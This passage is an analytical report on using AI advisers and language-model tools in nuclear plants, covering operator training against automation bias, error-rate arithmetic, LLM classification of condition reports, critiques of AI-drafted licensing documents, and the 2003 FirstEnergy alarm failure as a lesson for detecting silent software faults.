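The adviser's own mistakes are the best wrong answers for operators to practise with. Engineers who run hundreds of scenarios before installing it will collect real mistakes and the explanations that came with them. Instructors should pair each mistake with a case in which similar readings lead to similar advice that is correct. Otherwise trainees may learn that a "sensor fault" diagnosis is always wrong. In the physician trial, half the cases in one group had flawed recommendations. A course with that proportion would give instructors plenty of errors to observe, but it could also teach operators to expect far more errors than they will meet at work. They should know the adviser's measured error rate and that the course deliberately exceeds it.

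In the exercise with several runs, an instructor could first show ten answers, eight attributing the alarm to a sensor fault and two to a real rise. The crew would have to find a reading that shows which is right instead of accepting the majority answer. In the next case, all ten answers could agree and be wrong, because crews that saw only the first case might conclude that answers are safe to trust when they agree.

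Everyday use can't replace immediate feedback, because people often don't find out that an answer was wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about ChatGPT. Among those who used language models, 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change and 31% a significant loss. These self-reports don't show what anyone did with a wrong answer, but they suggest that people learn very different things from experience alone.

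The case for repeating the training after a model change rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Crews who have learned that the adviser misses slow leaks should check for leaks themselves. If a new version identifies leaks well but confuses two pumps, those crews will doubt good advice about leaks and be unprepared for the new weakness. Engineers could compare the two versions' answers on the test scenarios, and instructors could build a short session around the differences. If a change affects no diagnosis or explanation, a notice to crews might be enough.

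### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A course that makes operators more sceptical can increase their total errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 diagnoses, operators follow 60% of the adviser's 50 wrong answers and reject 5% of its right ones, which leads to 77.5 errors. If training cuts the share of wrong answers they follow to 30% but raises the share of right answers they reject to 8%, they follow 15 wrong answers and reject 76 right ones. That makes 91 errors, compared with 80 if they had worked without the adviser.

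Rejecting right advice hurts performance so much because right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice. Each extra percentage point of right advice that operators reject therefore cancels the benefit of a 19-point drop in how often they follow wrong advice. Even operators who caught all the adviser's errors would do worse than before the training if they rejected more than about 8.2% of its right answers.

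The result looks different when the example is split into routine and abnormal situations, assuming that the training changes behaviour equally in both.

| Situation | Adviser wrong | Errors by operators alone | Errors with adviser, before training | Errors with adviser, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (900) | 20 | 65 | 56 | 76.4 |
| Abnormal (100) | 30 | 15 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| All (1,000) | 50 | 80 | 77.5 | 91 |

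The course increases the total number of errors but cuts errors in abnormal events by about a third, to slightly fewer than operators would make without the adviser. A plant might reasonably accept this if routine errors only waste a technician's time and errors in abnormal events endanger the reactor. A better course would teach crews to be more suspicious of the adviser only in abnormal events, when it is wrong in 30% of cases, compared with about 2% in routine operation.

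The example also assumes that every operator who rejects correct advice ends up with a wrong diagnosis. A crew that doubts the advice and checks the redundant sensors will often still reach the right one. If trained operators recovered in half of those cases, total errors would fall from 91 to 53. Learning only to reject advice doesn't teach operators when to trust it, so training should reward checking and a correct final diagnosis, and record how long both took.

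Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often participants rejected a right diagnosis, so their results can't show whether the training made this more common. Such an increase is also much harder to detect than a fall in how often operators follow wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% in wrong advice followed, instructors need about 40 independent trials with wrong advice before the training and 40 after it. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in right advice rejected, they need about 1,060 trials with right advice before and 1,060 after. Forty operators would each have to judge 26 or 27 right recommendations before the training and as many afterwards, and more if some operators are consistently more sceptical than others. A small pilot could easily detect the improvement and miss the harm, so a plant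 has to measure both and include enough right advice in the test to make the rejection rate meaningful.

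## What use in working plants and past control-room failures show

Mistakes that AI tools make in daily use could be used in this kind of training, and many US nuclear plants had such tools by late 2026. The plants use them mainly for paperwork, so their experience is better evidence about office work than about advice in an emergency. Past control-room failures involved older software, but they show what can happen when operators rely on a system that has stopped working.

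### What US plants use AI for

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California was an early user of AI. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025) reports that staff there spent an estimated 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, about the work of seven full-time employees. A manager called the new AI search tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon supplied it, said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant".

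In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) and three industry bodies released a successor, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to their member plants across North America. NIVA answers questions in plain language, with citations to the source documents, and finds reports of past events at other plants. Both uses went through a six-month pilot. A third, guiding staff through troubleshooting, was still in development.

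Atomic Canyon reports that users have started to see benefits, but it gives no error rate. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in the company, but that investment isn't evidence that the answers are right.

Claims about how many plants use AI need similar care. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI that year and that most accepted. That doesn't show how many people at each plant use it or what they use it for. Nuclearn claims more than 65 US partners, but this isn't a count of plants, since the partners include NuScale, which designs small reactors.

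One Nuclearn product is for condition reports, in which employees record anything from a broken pump to a missed training session. A newer product, Equipment AI, comes closer to advising a control room. According to Nuclearn (2026), it combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms, and it is live at several plants. The company claims significant improvements in response time and diagnosis speed but publishes no figures, and a faster diagnosis can still be wrong. Decision support for operators that draws on simulator data is still only planned.

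Companies and laboratories also use language models for drafting. In a test by the US Department of Energy and its partners, AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The article does not give the number of errors in the draft or the time experts would need to check it.

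In all these uses, a person is supposed to check the output before relying on it. In their announcements, neither Atomic Canyon nor Nuclearn describes a tool that can operate plant equipment. Equipment AI reads plant data, but the engineers and other staff who use it decide what to do.

### Sorting condition reports in Canada

The best measurements of this kind of work come from Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian operator. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on deciding whether condition reports described safety events. These were mostly injuries, illness and hazards to workers, so the test didn't measure whether the model could recognise a threat to the reactor.

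The researchers collected 100,000 reports that people had already classified, of which 9,642 were safety-related. They tried five sets of instructions. The table scales three of the results to 100,000 reports with the same mix and adds a program that never flags anything.

| Method | Accuracy | Safety reports caught | Safety reports missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instructions | 29.3% | 99.2% | About 80 | About 70,600 |
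| Third instructions | 78.9% | 89.3% | About 1,030 | About 20,100 |
| Final instructions, cut-off at 70 out of 100 | 77.1% | 78% | About 2,120 | About 20,800 |
| Never flag a report | 90.4% | 0% | 9,642 | 0 |

The useless program has the highest accuracy because nine in ten reports are unrelated to safety. An AI adviser's overall accuracy can mislead plant staff in the same way.

De Costa and colleagues explain that the first instructions produced so many false alarms partly because employees tend to link almost any problem to safety, since this affects how soon someone fixes it. The model processed these remarks literally. The researchers then added managers' criteria to the instructions and explained that a repair justified on safety grounds isn't necessarily a safety event. An AI adviser in a control room could misinterpret local habits in shift logs in the same way, and a test that used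 only textbook language wouldn't reveal the problem.

The second set of instructions raised the model's accuracy to 51.1%. The paper says the model flagged 46.1% of safety reports, but this is probably the share of other reports that it correctly left unflagged. If so, the model flagged about 98% of safety reports, which fits the researchers' comment that it still flagged too many reports.

The final version asked for a score from 0 to 100 so that users could choose their own cut-off. The researchers call its results their best so far, but at the cut-off they highlight, it was less accurate than the third version and caught fewer safety reports. The third version therefore better served their aim of catching every safety event and letting people screen out false alarms. A lower cut-off would catch more safety reports but add false alarms.

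The scores may also look more precise than they are. An earlier version gave only multiples of 0.1, so the researchers told the model to use numbers such as 53 and 62. The scores became finer, but that doesn't show that a report scored 62 is more likely to concern safety than one scored 58.

De Costa and colleagues revised the instructions after studying the model's errors and don't describe setting aside fresh reports for a final test, so the results may be somewhat better than the plant would get with new reports. They also report no repeated runs. Jargon is another difficulty. De Costa's later thesis, *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry* (2025), describes local acronyms with several meanings and a method for detecting and expanding them before the text goes to the model.

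The researchers considered the tool good enough for a pilot in which people would make the final check. The pilot's safety depends on which reports those people read. If they read only the reports that the final version flags at a cut-off of 70, they would read about 28% of the reports and never see 22% of the safety events. If they still read every report, the tool only adds a second opinion, though its labels could make them less careful.

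### What records of office work can show

Condition reports are a good source of error rates because people classify them anyway, so a plant can compare the model's labels with theirs. The comparison is only fair if those people haven't seen the model's label first. A plant also has to sample the reports that the model didn't flag, because an audit of flagged reports alone would find none of the safety events the model missed. With the final Canadian instructions, about 3% of unflagged reports would be missed safety events, so a random sample of 300 should contain about nine.

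Records can also reveal drift. If a tool flags 28% of reports in January and 20% in June, either the reports have changed or the tool has. Rerunning a fixed set of old reports every month would show whether the tool has changed.

User habits are perhaps the most useful thing to record. NIVA cites its sources, and a log of each answer, like the one a plant would keep for its adviser, could show how often people open them. If the share of answers whose sources were opened fell from 60% to 10% in a year, staff would be checking less, even if the tool had made no serious mistake. Citations don't protect against every error, because the cited passage may support the answer even when the tool has left out a newer or more relevant document.

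Everyday records contain too few emergencies to establish how reliable a tool would be in one. If staff asked 50,000 questions in a year and only ten concerned an abnormal event in progress, ten right answers would show only that the failure rate for such questions was likely below about 26%.

An office record also usually contains only the errors that someone noticed. A plant with few reported mistakes may have an accurate tool or inattentive users, and experts would need to check randomly chosen answers to tell which.

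### Is the paperwork part of safety?

In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf question how harmless it is to use language models to write licensing documents, which explain why a plant is safe. The case for starting with paperwork is that a mistake in a document can't open a valve. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the purpose of this work is to ensure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them, and that a company doesn't gain that understanding if it generates the document without doing the reasoning.

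They also argue that a model can write a convincing document with subtle errors or omissions, and that reviewers are prone to automation bias. Careful review might take longer than writing the document without AI. As support, they cite a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI. That trial tested programming with tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about licence applications in late 2026. They also cite a more relevant NASA report, which found no substantiated evidence that language models can appropriately write the arguments in a safety case. The report warned that automation may change the human's job in a way that makes the person likely to fail.

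They are less persuasive when they contrast chatbots' low scores on factual questions with the reliability expected of nuclear systems. A wrong quiz answer isn't comparable to a failed safety system, and a drafting tool that can search the relevant documents will have a different error rate from a chatbot answering from memory.

The industry replies that experts review every output. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI can do perhaps 70% to 90% of the work, but that the expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it. FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, an information technology official at the NRC, told a symposium that experts are "always validating" what the software produces.

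This reply describes a policy and doesn't show how well the reviews work. The experiments on automated advice give reason to doubt that people catch most plausible errors just because they are responsible for them. A company could measure this by planting 50 realistic errors, including missing conditions, in AI drafts and counting how many its reviewers find. If they found 45, the 95% interval for their detection rate would be 78% to 97%. The company should also record the hours reviewers spend and compare the results with those for documents that experts wrote themselves.

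Even if reviewers caught every error, that wouldn't fully answer Guerra and Khlaaf's objection, because a reviewer can correct a document without being able to explain the plant's safety case. The responsible engineers should have to defend the safety case without the document in front of them. The objection applies much less to using AI to find an old procedure, but it does apply to using AI for condition reports if the people who used to read them lose touch with what is going wrong at the plant.

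### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms in 2003

Equipment AI and similar tools depend on a steady supply of plant data. The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows what can happen when software that monitors such data fails without alerting anyone. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) reconstructed the events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*.

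Two organisations monitored the grid around Cleveland, Ohio. FirstEnergy operated the lines there, and its control room relied on software to sound an alarm when a line failed. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability across a wider region. It used a state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into a consistent picture of the network. Another program used that picture to calculate whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line.

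| Time | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for a line in Indiana | An analyst turned off its automatic runs to fix the problem, then forgot to turn them back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled | The operators received no warning |
| 14:41 | The main server that ran the alarm software failed, and a backup took over | Computer staff received an automatic page, but the operators still didn't know about the alarms |
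| 14:54 | The backup server failed too | Computer staff began restarting the servers |
| 15:05 | A 345,000-volt line touched a tree and shut off | No alarm sounded |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finished the restart | They didn't check with the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still dead |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touched trees and shut off | No alarm sounded |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that the system wasn't working properly | The control room had begun to recognise the problem |
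| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator was fully back in automatic operation | There were about two minutes left |
| 16:06 | An overloaded fourth line shut off, and failures spread across the region | |

The alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up. When the main server failed, the system moved the stalled program to the backup server, where it remained stalled. The backup protected against a broken server but not against a fault in the program, so the system was vulnerable to a common-cause failure.

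Measurements were still reaching the control room, and an operator who opened the right display could have seen that a line was out. After both servers failed, though, some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The operators also had no obvious reason to look. They were used to hearing an alarm when a line failed, so they took silence to mean that none had.

They held to this even when a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, gave them contrary evidence. A line the two companies shared had briefly shut off and reconnected at 14:27. When American Electric Power phoned at 15:19 to confirm the event, the FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarm and so no sign of a problem, although the call was a reason to doubt the alarm system.

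MISO might have caught the problem, but its state estimator was out of use for most of the afternoon. Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the automatic runs were off and restarted them. By then another line had failed in Ohio, and the estimator didn't have that line's correct status either, so it again produced no usable result until 15:41. Different faults in different software left two organisations unable to monitor the same grid properly during the same hours.

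### What an adviser must reveal about itself

An adviser has to show operators when it isn't working or is using old data. Otherwise, they can't tell whether it has checked and found nothing or hasn't checked since 14:14. The IAEA's advice to treat every alarm as correct doesn't help when an alarm fails to sound.

A separate program should test the whole path from the plant data to the operator's screen, because alarm software can stall while it is still running, as FirstEnergy's did. Every minute, for example, the program could send in an artificial fault, clearly marked as a test, and confirm that the right message comes out. This test would have exposed FirstEnergy's fault within a minute or two, and the first of the three lines to hit a tree didn't fail until 51 minutes after the alarms stopped.

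If one test in 1,000 failed by accident, operators would see about 1.4 false warnings a day, which would be a nuisance. Waiting for two failures in a row would reduce this to about one every two years, if the accidental failures were independent, but would delay real warnings by a minute. For a language model that takes many seconds to answer, engineers could test the data supply every minute and send a complete diagnostic question less often.

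Stale data needs a separate check. If the connection that supplies coolant temperatures freezes at 13:40, just before the slow rise begins, the adviser will report a stable temperature to both crews at the shift handover. Its answers will be consistent because its input never changes, so a good consistency score would not reveal the fault.

The software that lists the adviser's readings and their times should therefore also withhold the diagnosis when a reading is too old. The age limit has to depend on the measurement, since a pressure reading from ten seconds ago might be useless in a fast transient, while a tank level that old is fine. The time must come from the instrument or the equipment nearest to it, because a computer further along could keep resending the last value with a new time and make an old reading look fresh. Software can also flag a value that has stayed exactly the same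 for longer than normal measurement noise would allow.

The language model shouldn't run any of these checks, because it could write a fluent diagnosis from incomplete data without mentioning the gap. When a check fails, the main screen should replace the adviser's last answer with a message such as "No advice: temperature data 14 minutes old". The warning has to reach both the operators and the computer staff. After a repair, the two groups should confirm together that the adviser works before the crew relies on it again.

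### The limits of one incident

The blackout is a single case, so it can't show how often an AI adviser would fail silently, or whether it would do so more often than conventional software. FirstEnergy's alarm program contained no language model, and people studied its failure because it ended in disaster. Other control rooms may have lost their alarms for an hour on a quiet day without consequences.

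It also cannot show that working alarms would have prevented the blackout. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to trim trees and for not understanding how vulnerable its system was. The first three lines failed while carrying less than their rated load, because the trees beneath them had grown too tall. However, the task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have stopped the wider collapse. Operators who knew the first three lines had failed would have had a reason to consider this, but nobody can know whether they would have acted in time.

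A reactor crew also has protections that FirstEnergy's operators lacked, including an automatic protection system that acts whether or not anyone notices an alarm. The lesson that carries over best is that operators can assume all is well when software of any kind reports nothing. The AutoCAMS experiments, in which students overlooked faults that their aid hadn't reported, independently support this.
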